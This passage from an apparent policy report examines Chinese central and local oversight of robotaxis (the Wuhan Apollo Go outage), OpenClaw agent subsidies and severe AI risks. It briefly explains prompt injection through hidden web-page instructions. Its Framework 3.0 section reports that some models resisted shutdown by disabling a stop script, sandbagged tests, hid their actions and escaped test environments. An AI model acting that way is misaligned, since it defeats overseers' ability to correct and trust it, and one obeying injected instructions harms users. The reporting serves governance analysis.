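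Baidu has its headquarters in Beijing, so Wuhan probably gained less tax from it than a home city would. The larger benefit was to Wuhan's own car industry. Dongfeng, a state-owned carmaker based in Wuhan, has shown its own self-driving technology in the test zone, according to China Daily's *WEDZ pioneers smart vehicles, intelligent infrastructure* (2025). Wuhan also gained a reputation, which it had to defend against competing cities. More than 50 cities had issued rules for self-driving vehicles by January 2025, according to An's *Over 50 Chinese Cities Issue Self-Driving, Intelligent Connected Vehicle Rules*. Guangzhou's draft plan for its car industry calls for 10,000 commercial driverless vehicles by 2027. Shanghai had opened 5,239 kilometres of test roads by the end of 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development*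 (2026), and its January 2026 plan aims for more than 6 million passenger trips by 2027.

Wuhan's rules were therefore looser in that they allowed more driving in more places, and sooner. It is less clear that they set lower safety standards for each car.

### What Wuhan required for emergencies

Wuhan's own regulation on connected vehicles took effect in March 2025, after the provincial legislature approved it. Caixin Global's *China Clears More Obstacles for Robotaxis* (2025) treated it as permission for the industry to go ahead. Amara's summary, in *China's Wuhan city issues regulations to promote intelligent connected vehicle development*, lists support for research, mapping, computing platforms and commercial services, but no duties on remote support or breakdowns, though a short summary could easily omit them. The transport ministry's guidelines applied in Wuhan anyway. The regulation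 also calls for telecommunications companies to build fast and reliable networks for the cars, but it is unclear whether it specifies what a car should do when the network fails.

Shanghai was more explicit, requiring companies that run driverless cars to have a remote monitoring system and "emergency interveners" who can take control of the car and hold the right driving licence (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2024). But these safeguards also depend on a working connection. If a company loses contact with its whole fleet, its remote operators cannot help, however many it employs.

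In January 2025, when hundreds of driverless cars were already on Wuhan's streets, the transport ministry's research institute was still preparing a detailed, voluntary industry standard for how remote operators should work.

There had also been warning signs in 2024. In July several Apollo Go cars stalled in Wuhan and caused a traffic jam, and in August a mapping fault interrupted the service. Consumer Daily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (roughly, "Users Test Apollo Go's Return to Parts of Wuhan", 2026) mentions both incidents. The fleet appears to have kept growing after each.

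### The failure of 31 March

Wuhan police received the first reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped. That was perhaps a quarter of the fleet if it still had about 400 cars, or a tenth if it had more than 1,000, as Caixin Global reported.

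*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Lu said his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls, and the app showed the trip as still under way. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car cited a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded. Baidu offered him two free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers.

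Another passenger pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached an employee who told him to get out and promised a refund. Yet another said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to Phoenix Technology's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) (roughly, "Apollo Go Reportedly Resumes Service in Wuhan"). Baidu evidently had emergency staff, but too few to handle a hundred emergencies at once.

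Police said nobody was injured. Videos showed that other vehicles had run into the back of some of the stationary cars, and Caixin Global also mentions minor collisions. The absence of injuries was partly luck, since this happened on a fast road at night.

### What caused it

The police said that the preliminary cause was a system failure and that they were still investigating. Baidu gave no official explanation. Its customer service first told reporters that it knew nothing of a widespread fault and could check only individual cars, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Customer service also told Wang that the service had resumed, although Baidu suspended all rides in the city on 1 April.

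Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system and that the driving software itself had not failed. Phoenix Technology later described a failure in the cloud. An industry insider quoted by a Shanghai news outlet suggested that the cars had run a safety check and stopped on purpose. These accounts are compatible, since a car that loses its connection may be programmed to stop, though Zhu said it should pull over first.

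A similar failure had happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled the traffic lights and cars belonging to Waymo, the American robotaxi company, blocked roads and delayed emergency vehicles. Wuhan's eagerness to promote robotaxis cannot have caused that failure, so the failure in Wuhan alone is not evidence of lax local inspection. To show that inspection was lax, one would need to know whether Wuhan had tested what happened when the connection failed, or had excused Baidu from such a test.

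On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of its investigation. By early September, when Consumer Daily's article appeared, neither the city nor Baidu had explained the cause or said what they had changed.

### Two weeks to a meeting, four weeks to a freeze

On 14 April officials from the three ministries met local authorities. They ordered a nationwide campaign of "self-inspection and rectification", closer supervision of tests and better emergency plans, according to Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). The offices that called the meeting included MIIT's department for vehicles and the police ministry's traffic bureau (Internet Info Agency, 2026). They were to some extent reviewing their own policy, since MIIT had helped build Wuhan's test zone.

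On 29 April Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the authorities had also stopped issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles, which need no human intervention in the conditions they are designed for. Companies could not add cars, begin new tests or move into new cities. The Star ran the report as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Reuters could not confirm the story at first, and the ministries did not comment.

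The freeze was broad, but existing fleets could keep running, apart from Baidu's in Wuhan. Two rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said their services were operating normally, and Pony AI was still preparing to enter Changsha and Hangzhou. Shares in both fell by about 2 per cent on the day of the report, and Baidu's fell by as much as 3.9 per cent.

Cities continued to promote the technology. On 6 May Chongqing issued rules for testing self-driving cars on its expressways. On 25 May Shenzhen's legislature revised its law on connected vehicles, effective 1 July, according to the city's official gazette. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) calls it the first major revision of the country's oldest local law on the subject. Both cities had probably begun this work before the outage, and neither was disobeying the order, which concerned permits. But neither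 waited for the results of the national safety review that was under way.

### The return of permits

Regulators finished the review in late June and began to issue permits again, city by city, according to a Bloomberg report of 24 July, carried by The Star as *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). The freeze had lasted about three months. One of the first new permits went to Momenta, a self-driving company, for trials in Shenzhen. By October local authorities were issuing permits as advanced as Xpeng's.

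Official totals do not help to date the freeze. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues more than 20,000 intelligent connected vehicle test licenses* (2026) attributes the figure of more than 20,000 to MIIT and gives it as the figure for 2026. It is more likely cumulative, because the same announcement mentions 57,000 kilometres of opened roads, about eleven times as much as Shanghai had opened by the end of 2025.

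Apollo Go restarted cautiously in Wuhan, a city that had been very keen on the service. Residents saw its cars again from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August people could book rides in three districts, all away from the busiest central streets, though users in one of them, Caidian, waited a long time without getting a car.

On 18 August Baidu changed the warning that passengers accept when they book. It now lists network failures, lost communications, hacking and power cuts as known risks, and states that the technology is still being tested. Anyone who orders a ride is taken to accept these risks voluntarily.

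### New national rules

A week later, China's national legislature began its first review of a revised Road Traffic Safety Law. Under the draft, a self-driving car would have to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules and be registered before it could use public roads. The manufacturer or importer would be held responsible for traffic violations committed while the system was driving. If the company denied that the system was responsible, it would have to prove its claim.

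OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, attributes this proposal to the outage. That is at best partly right, because the police ministry had included self-driving cars in a 2021 draft revision of the same law. MIIT had also been preparing a compulsory safety standard before the outage. Its consultation closed on 13 April, the day before the ministries' meeting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on safety requirements* (2026). The outage may have made the law and the standard more urgent, but central officials already knew that local permits were not enough.

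Four regulators have also started a one-year national campaign to check carmakers' development work and whether their products match what they were approved to build, according to AutoTechInsight's *China launches one-year intelligent connected vehicle safety inspection campaign*. In November 2026 a national committee published six draft guides on AI in vehicles, including one on risk assessment. The guides would not be compulsory, according to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

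### Strong control, or control after the fact?

Within about four weeks, the central government halted expansion across the country in an industry it wanted to win. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it cannot restrain cities. The United States had no federal law on driverless cars and introduced none after the San Francisco failure, as Gioino (2026) points out in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*.

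But the freeze came after the failure, and earlier interventions also came only after problems had arisen. Bloomberg counted the freeze as at least the second pause related to Baidu. In 2024 people in Wuhan protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work. Late that year regulators stopped approvals for several months, then resumed them in early 2025. Only Bloomberg's unnamed sources describe this pause directly, but it is consistent with Zhai (2025), who wrote in Caixin Weekly that January that the policy light had turned green "once more". The pause was a response to public anger about jobs, so it shows that the centre can halt permits, but not that the centre was watching for technical faults.

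In April 2025 MIIT summoned about 60 representatives of car companies and told them to stop exaggerating what their driving systems could do. The meeting followed a crash that killed three people in a Xiaomi car with its driver-assistance system switched on, according to Caixin Global's *State Reins In ‘Autonomous’ Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025). The smaller stalls in Wuhan in July 2024 were a better warning of what happened in 2026 than either the protests or the crash, but there is no sign that they led to any national action on emergency plans.

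The local governments that had granted the permits also reviewed their own supervision, much as cities once measured their own air quality. The freeze gave them a strong reason to finish the review, but not necessarily to do it well, because a city that found a serious fault would have had to admit that it had approved a dangerous service and could expect to wait longer to get its permits back.

The ministries may have checked the results rather than accepting every report without question, since permits returned gradually and in only some cities at first. Nobody has published the local reports or said whether any city failed, so the public cannot tell how thorough any review was.

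### The four conditions in Wuhan

Wuhan clearly meets two of the conditions, since it gained from Apollo Go and had more enforcement power over it than any local government has over a chatbot. It does not meet the condition that the locality bears little of the harm, because the cars blocked the city's roads, frightened its residents and occupied its police, and the city lost the service for months.

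An accident can quickly end local support for robotaxis, as it did in Zhuzhou, a smaller city in Hunan province. The bike-sharing company Hello began a robotaxi trial there in August 2025. In December one of its cars dragged pedestrians underneath it, and the trial stopped.

However, the freeze also penalized careful cities for Wuhan's carelessness, since Shenzhen and Guangzhou could not approve new cars because of the failure there. A national freeze is a good way to stop a common fault, but it does little to make one city stricter than its rivals.

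The last condition, that the central government cannot see a lapse or correct it quickly, holds only before the outage. Until then, the centre apparently did not know, or did not mind, that so many cars could stop in the same way at once. When the cars stalled, it found out almost immediately and acted within weeks.

Even so, the case does not establish the weakening claim. Nobody has shown that Wuhan ignored a central rule, and the transport ministry had explicitly allowed cities to approve taxis with no staff on board. Oversight failed less because Wuhan defied the centre than because both wanted driverless cars on the road before either had good rules for a mass failure.

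### Why a stalled car is easier to see

Wuhan's police could tell that something was wrong without access to Baidu's systems. A stopped robotaxi blocks a lane, carries its operator's name, and has a passenger with a phone. When a hundred stop, videos appear from all over the city within an hour, and no local official could plausibly have hidden the failure from Beijing.

A user may not notice a flaw in an AI model, because the flaw may matter only when someone asks an unusual question. The developer often holds the only records that would show what happened.

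In Wuhan, too, the company holds the records that would explain the failure, so the draft law's rule on proof could matter more than another round of inspections. To deny responsibility for a violation, Baidu would have to produce its data. But the rule covers traffic violations by cars already on the road, so it would not require a company to reveal a weakness that has not yet caused one.

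## OpenClaw subsidies and the central security warnings

In March 2026, some Chinese districts, development zones and small cities offered to subsidise the use of OpenClaw, a software agent. In the same weeks, central agencies warned that it was insecure. Unlike a stalled robotaxi, which blocks a street, a faulty software agent may do its damage inside one person's computer.

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets an AI model operate a user's computer and online accounts. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. The user chooses a model from any company to do the reasoning. According to *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026), OpenClaw provides instructions for breaking a goal into steps, connections to tools such as email and calendars, and a memory of earlier work. The program's logo is a red lobster, so Chinese users call running it "raising a lobster".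 One Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for help installing it.

### Why an agent is harder to secure than a chatbot

Unlike a chatbot, an agent such as OpenClaw can act on a bad answer without a person deciding what to do with it. To be useful, OpenClaw needs access to private data, a way to send information out, and permission to read material written by strangers. One researcher called this combination a "lethal trifecta", according to the Bloomberg report *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (The Star, 2026). If an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an agent that reads the page may follow them as if they came from its user and hand over passwords or files.

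An agent can also do harm without an attacker. Gordon mentions agents that deleted emails and libraries of code, and one user described an agent that sent hundreds of unwanted messages.

The CAC's filing procedure hardly addresses these product and cyber safety risks, because a model that passes can still be dangerous inside a program that has permission to delete files.

### Six weeks of offers and warnings

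Shenzhen was already promoting "one-person companies", in which a founder uses AI to do work that would otherwise need staff. The city's plan took effect on 1 January 2026 and aims for more than ten communities of these companies by the end of 2027, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026). Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, cited this plan when it published its OpenClaw subsidies in March.

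| Date (2026) | Warnings and restrictions | Local offers and promotion |
|---|---|---|
| February | Regulators and state media begin to raise security concerns | |
| 7 March | | Longgang publishes its draft |
| 9 March | People's Daily interviews an expert on the dangers of agents | Wuxi High-Tech Zone publishes its draft |
| 10 March | National emergency response centre issues an alert | Longhua, another Shenzhen district, publishes its draft |
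| By 11 March | State bodies, state firms and banks receive notices; MIIT's vulnerability database publishes advice | Changshu, Hefei High-Tech Zone and Nanjing's Qixia district announce measures |
| About 12 March | Industrial firms receive a separate warning | |
| 13 March | A centre under the Ministry of Public Security issues an alert | |
| 14 March | | Longgang holds an OpenClaw conference |
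| By 16 March | | Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district announces measures |
| 22 March | Emergency response centre and an industry association publish guidelines | |
| 6 April | | Longgang's consultation closes |
| 17 April | Emergency response centre issues a further advisory | |

Longgang and Wuxi published their drafts before the main official alerts, so they cannot have been defying them. They had probably heard about the security concerns, though, since a Reuters report in The Standard says that regulators and state media had been raising them for about a month when Longgang acted.

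### What Longgang offered

Longgang's draft, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* (2026) (roughly, "Measures to Support OpenClaw and One-Person Companies in Longgang"), contains ten measures and would last three years. Its main subsidy for users is a "digital employee" voucher, which companies could use to recover up to 40 per cent of the cost of buying or building OpenClaw agents, with a limit of 2 million yuan a year. A company that spends more than 5 million yuan in a year would therefore recover less than 40 per cent.

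Developers could also receive up to 2 million yuan for contributing important code to international open-source communities, publishing add-ons for local industries or connecting OpenClaw to robots. The district would encourage platforms to open "lobster service zones" that install the program for free. It would pay half the cost of related data services and 30 per cent of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device ready to run the agent.

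One-person companies would get up to two months of free housing and up to 18 months of discounted office space. New arrivals in approved communities would also get three months of free computing. The largest sum in the draft, 10 million yuan, is for investing in early-stage one-person companies through the district's existing funds. Gordon describes this as a grant, but the draft describes it as equity investment, so Longgang would own part of the companies and gain if they grew.

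The draft does not require subsidy recipients to secure the software. The district could have made payment conditional on basic precautions, such as running the agent on a separate machine, at almost no cost to itself.

### How other places followed

In *China's OpenClaw push*, a note for the consultancy Sinolytics, Yuqi Cheng (2026) counted six draft packages within a week. They came from three urban districts, two high-tech zones and Changshu, a small city in Jiangsu province. The terms below are mainly from a digest by Xinhua and a survey of local policies by China Securities Journal (2026). Those for Qixia also draw on GMT8 Press' *Nanjing Qixia District and Jiangning District issue "Raise Crayfish" policy* (2026).

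| Place | Main offers | Security terms |
|---|---|---|
| Longgang district, Shenzhen | 40% of agent projects, up to 2 million yuan a year; equity up to 10 million | None |
| Wuxi High-Tech Zone | Up to 5 million for robotics and inspection technology; up to three years of free office space | Certification, limits on permissions, security drills |
| Changshu | Up to 3 million for platforms that install OpenClaw and train users; 30% of manufacturing projects, up to 1 million | Security certification service for add-ons |
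| Hefei High-Tech Zone | Computing vouchers up to 10 million, model vouchers up to 2 million, data vouchers up to 1 million | None reported |
| Xiaoshan district, Hangzhou | Fund of 50 million; 100 units of housing | None reported |
| Qixia district, Nanjing | Free installation and computing; help with model fees | Advice on data rules and secure use |

Longhua offered more than any of the six, with up to 20 million yuan for a platform serving the whole agent industry, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026). It also offered up to 5 million yuan to companies whose algorithms appear on one of the CAC's filing lists, which is 25 times the maximum that Guangzhou's Haizhu district pays for a first algorithm filing. Algorithm filing does not test whether an agent is secure, so this large subsidy does very little for safety.

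Wuxi's draft was the strictest. Cloud platforms that offer OpenClaw would have to give it only the permissions it needs, block its access to sensitive folders and hold regular security drills. Anyone deploying it would also need a certificate showing that it works with Chinese technology. This requirement would probably help Chinese suppliers more than it would improve security, because an agent running on Chinese chips can still follow instructions hidden in a web page.

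*Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* (Cang, 2026) dates the draft to Monday 9 March, a day before the emergency response centre's alert and two days before the recommendation in MIIT's database to limit permissions. Wuxi therefore added these duties before the formal warnings, though the earlier concerns may have prompted it to do so.

Cheng argues that local governments have begun to compete over how many agents run in their territory and how much computing those agents use, instead of competing for companies and workers. Subsidies for use fit this argument, and they would suit a place with idle data centres. But the drafts also include plenty of older-style incentives to attract companies and workers. Longgang would pay graduates up to 100,000 yuan to register as residents, and Changshu would subsidise high-speed rail fares for people travelling from Shanghai.

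An official in an eastern province gave a simpler explanation in Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*. She said that her province had little basis for an AI industry, but that officials had to talk about AI constantly, "otherwise you may appear to lag behind". Her city was preparing its own OpenClaw policies. A year earlier it had pushed DeepSeek, but its staff had since mostly switched to ByteDance's Doubao. An official with this motive needs to announce a policy, but has much less reason to care whether anyone uses the software or uses it safely.

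### What the central agencies asked for

Most of the central warnings gave advice on using OpenClaw safely, without telling people to stop using it. The National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team, the central body that issued the 10 March alert, called the program's default security settings "extremely fragile" (China Daily, 2026). It advised institutions and individuals to tighten network controls, check the source of plugins and install updates.

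MIIT's vulnerability database followed with a list of six things to do and six to avoid, drawn up with agent providers and security companies. The list advises users to install the official version, keep it off the open internet, and require a person to approve important actions such as deleting files. It also advises party and government bodies to use security software to reduce the risk, so the central government probably had not imposed a blanket ban on their use of OpenClaw.

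The guidelines of 22 March were more demanding. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that they advised individuals not to install the program on everyday work computers or let it handle sensitive personal data. Anyone who followed this advice strictly would lose much of the benefit of a personal assistant, since email and calendars are full of such data. The guidelines also asked cloud providers to carry out security assessments and strengthen their basic protections. The centre issued another advisory on 17 April, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

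The authorities were much stricter with the state's own staff. By 11 March, government agencies and state firms, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to unnamed sources in The Star's report. Some notices also banned it from personal phones on the employer's network, and one source said a ban covered the families of military personnel. Other notices only required prior approval. China's central bank also warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

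The warning to industrial firms came closest to contradicting the local offers, since Wuxi and Changshu had by then offered to pay for OpenClaw's use in manufacturing. According to the warning, as published by Huanqiu, an agent might ignore an operator, issue its own commands, halt a production line or damage machinery. OpenClaw already had more than 80 known vulnerabilities, and the warning advised firms, as a rule, not to give it system-level access.

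A factory could take the subsidy and still follow the advice, for instance by letting an agent examine photographs of finished parts but not control the machines. Wuxi's limits on permissions would push cloud platforms toward this kind of restricted access. Changshu's certification service might catch a malicious add-on, but it would not stop a factory from giving a legitimate one too much access.

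### No final rules and no recorded payments

Longgang took comments on its draft until 6 April but does not appear to have published a final version or a list of recipients. No final text from Wuxi seems to be available either, and the known terms for the other places date from March. The available evidence therefore does not show whether the warnings led local governments to cut the amounts, change the conditions or add security requirements.

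Longgang's AI subsidies for robot projects suggest how much the district still had to do before it could pay anyone under its OpenClaw draft. The robot subsidies have final measures, detailed implementation rules and an application guide for 2026. A company that supplies the technology receives 40 per cent of its award once the district approves the project and the rest after the work passes inspection. The OpenClaw draft still left its starting date blank. The district may have supported OpenClaw projects under its general AI measures instead, but there is no public sign of this.

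Some help did reach users. The week before Longgang's conference on 14 March, a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission trained thousands of people to use OpenClaw. At the conference, engineers from Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, installed the program for free and gave out trial access to their own version, Kimi Claw. The centre under the police ministry had warned the day before that many installations were open to attack.

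The Qianhai Authority's *前海OPC社区配套支持措施* (roughly, "Supporting Measures for Qianhai's One-Person Company Communities") included OpenClaw installation in a free trial of up to three months for one-person companies in the Shenzhen zone. The document seems to date from around the start of April. If so, a local government was still willing to promote OpenClaw after the March warnings.

Other places supported one-person companies without tying the money to OpenClaw. Beijing's E-Town offered founders awards of up to 500,000 yuan, paid over three years, in *2026年亦城人才·人工智能超级个体（OPC）认定办事指南* (2026) (roughly, "Guide to Recognition as an AI Super-Individual in E-Town"). The guide allows a "one-person company" to have up to ten employees.

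### Defiance or tolerance?

Longgang's behaviour is the best evidence that districts defied a central safety judgement. The district held its conference after several official warnings. Its draft offered awards of up to 1 million yuan for OpenClaw projects in fields including government services, just as central notices were restricting the program on government computers.

Futian, another Shenzhen district, went further and used OpenClaw in its own offices. It launched an assistant based on a modified version over the weekend of 7 March, according to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026). The assistant checks seven types of document when a business applies to change a health permit, and gives staff an opinion within minutes. It also analyses public complaints. The company that built the assistant says it runs on the government's external network, under existing cloud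 security.

But China Daily praised the assistant on 13 March, two days after Bloomberg reported the restrictions. The newspaper belongs to the party's central propaganda department, which is very unlikely to have publicized a district's disobedience. Futian may have had approval, or the notices may not have applied to a modified version on a protected network.

Other evidence also suggests that the central government tolerated the local trials. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* interprets the government's position as tacit permission with concern about security, and notes that it had issued no unified policy. The National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed platform, gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens, the units of text that models process, to use within two weeks. It then charged 0.1 yuan per million, so the gift was worth only 1 yuan and mattered mainly as a sign of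 approval. Longgang also presented its draft as part of the central government's AI Plus plan.

Journalists covering the warnings did not report any central order for a district to withdraw its offer. The central government almost certainly knew about the offers, since districts published them for comment and state newspapers reported them. It had also just restricted OpenClaw at the banks and state firms, which showed that it could act quickly where it wanted to.

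Tolerance is therefore the better explanation, but the central government had not necessarily weighed the risks and approved the subsidies. Some central bodies issued warnings while others promoted AI, so a district could cite whichever it preferred. This fits fragmented authoritarianism quite well, except that much of the disagreement was within the central government.

The districts also had little power to weaken enforcement, because the central advice was mostly voluntary and districts were not responsible for approving OpenClaw or inspecting every computer that ran it. But they could increase the number of installations, and with it the number of people exposed to attack. The harm from a stolen password or a malicious add-on could easily fall on people outside the district. Local promotion may therefore have increased the risk without weakening central oversight, because there was little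 oversight of private users to begin with.

### The companies, the two largest AI cities and the end of the craze

Large companies probably did more than districts to spread OpenClaw. Tencent held a free installation session in Shenzhen on 6 March, the day before Longgang published its draft. At least eight of the 15 national champions sold or supported a version of OpenClaw, or connected their products to it: Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, SenseTime, Huawei, JD.com, Qihoo 360 and Xiaomi.

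Nikkei Asia notes that the Chinese versions use Chinese models and process data on domestic servers or on the user's own machine. This addresses the concern that data will leave the country, but it does not stop an agent from following instructions on a malicious web page. The emergency response centre noted in its first alert that the big cloud platforms offered one-click installation. The central government could have ordered the platforms to stop offering it, which would have affected far more users than cancelling Longgang's subsidies, but the published guidelines only asked them to improve their security.

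Cheng reports that Beijing and Shanghai, the two cities with the most filed AI models, issued no incentives specifically for OpenClaw in March. But Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026) includes Shanghai among the cities backing the program, and China Policy lists its competitions, help for start-ups and meetings with investors. Both cities already had general AI subsidies and so had less need for a special one, which makes the lack of OpenClaw incentives only weak evidence that they took the warnings more seriously than other cities did.

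By September the craze had faded. China had reportedly overtaken the United States in OpenClaw users in the spring, but Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* that the United States now had more copies running. A Chinese technology outlet had called OpenClaw a "relic of the past", mainly because it was hard to set up and the tokens it used were expensive. Cost and inconvenience therefore probably limited its use more than the security warnings did.

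## Severe risks from the most capable models

The central agencies that warned about OpenClaw mostly gave advice, and they have treated severe risks in much the same way. Central bodies have described these risks in more detail each year since 2024, but have turned very little of this into duties for developers. Cities can only be lenient about rules that exist, so the claim that they weaken central rules depends first on what those rules are.

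### What is binding and what is voluntary

| Measure | Date | Status | Coverage of severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing of public-facing generative models | Since 2023 | Binding | None in the 31 risks that decide the pass rate |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Binding, but with no new duties on AI | A general clause on AI |
| Company safety commitments | Two rounds by July 2025 | Voluntary | Slightly more in the second round |
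| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Voluntary | Loss of control, abuse of open models |
| AI emergency-response guidelines | 2025 | Voluntary | A brief mention |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Guidelines, worded as requirements | Loss of control during operation |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Voluntary | Loss of control, deception of testers, autonomous cyberattacks |
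| State security minister's article | September 2026 | No legal force | Cyberattacks, among six risks |

The AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law mainly commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter issue from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, concludes that the clause adds no legal requirements. China has no comprehensive AI law, but a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that the government was speeding up research on one, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

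The May 2026 guidelines come closest to a set of duties. In them, the CAC and other agencies told developers of agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and to leave final decisions to the user. The guidelines apply to agents in use, so they would not require developers to find out what a new model can do before releasing it.

Since its 2023 rules on generative AI, the CAC has preferred to work through TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the committee's annual frameworks as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without new binding rules. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Framework 2.0 is not binding but may preview later standards and regulations.

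A voluntary document can gain force in China. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) (roughly, "AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again"), called Framework 3.0 a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Framework 3.0 would gain force if the CAC tied it to an approval, as it has done with the recommended standard for filing chatbots.

### From a hypothetical danger to reported behaviour

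Official thinking has moved quickly across the three frameworks. In 2024 TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In 2025 it added that such a system might emerge after a sudden leap in intelligence. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, describes what models have reportedly already done. Some refused to shut down and disabled the script that would have stopped them. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems.

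TC260 also says that a closed model's safeguards are hard for outsiders to check, while anyone can remove them from an open model, and the developer cannot then send a fix to every copy. In its preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and asks whether humans will be able to predict and control the result.

The same document calls AI innovation and development the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*). On catastrophic risks, its principles call for research into norms that countries could agree on, but they do not set a level of danger at which a developer has to stop.

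In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) (roughly, "What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On"), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still needed routine specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These are more ordinary problems than a model that can help build a weapon. Another expert described a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators, though much of it still has to be built if Wang is right.

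### The state security minister's list

The day before TC260 published Framework 3.0, the CAC's journal carried an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, on six risks from AI. The first is the effect on political security and the second is the change in cyber offence and defence, according to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). Under the second, Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, but gave no example of an attack.

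Chen's order of priorities fits the filing standard, which lists breaches of "socialist core values" first. His examples matter more here, because if the danger comes from American models, the natural response is to strengthen China's defences and build equally capable Chinese models. A rule that slowed Chinese developers would then look like a mistake. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported both parts of this position on the same day.

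Xi Jinping has gone somewhat further than his minister. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI should always remain under human control. According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the speech contains his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but he probably did not mean what safety researchers abroad mean by it.

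People who attended the conference also disagreed about how much had changed. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin writes that regulators still care mainly about content and information security, and that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get far with them. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, calls Xi's remarks groundbreaking and thinks China has settled the question of whether advanced AI needs dedicated safety institutions. Framework 3.0, which came out two months later, supports Triolo on what officials now discuss, but Graylin still seems to be right about what they require.

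### What the developers do

Graylin's contacts told him that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research goal. A company with that attitude will test for forbidden content, because it must do so to file a chatbot with regulators, but it has much less reason to test whether the chatbot would help someone with weapons.

Companies have made some safety commitments beyond what the law requires. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers the first set, which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) organised. A second round in July 2025 put marginally more weight on preventing severe risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. DeepSeek did not join it. AI Frontiers also found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the international Seoul commitments had fulfilled them,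 and that companies elsewhere had complied unevenly too. Zhipu's signature in 2024 is therefore weaker evidence of its conduct than it first appeared.

In August 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good at hacking as American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the flaws were of critical or high severity. But it held back the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and alter a copy, because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. A delay gives software makers time to repair flaws, but it also benefits Zhipu commercially, because customers have to pay the company for access in the meantime.

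Other developers have published less that bears on severe risk, or have acted later:

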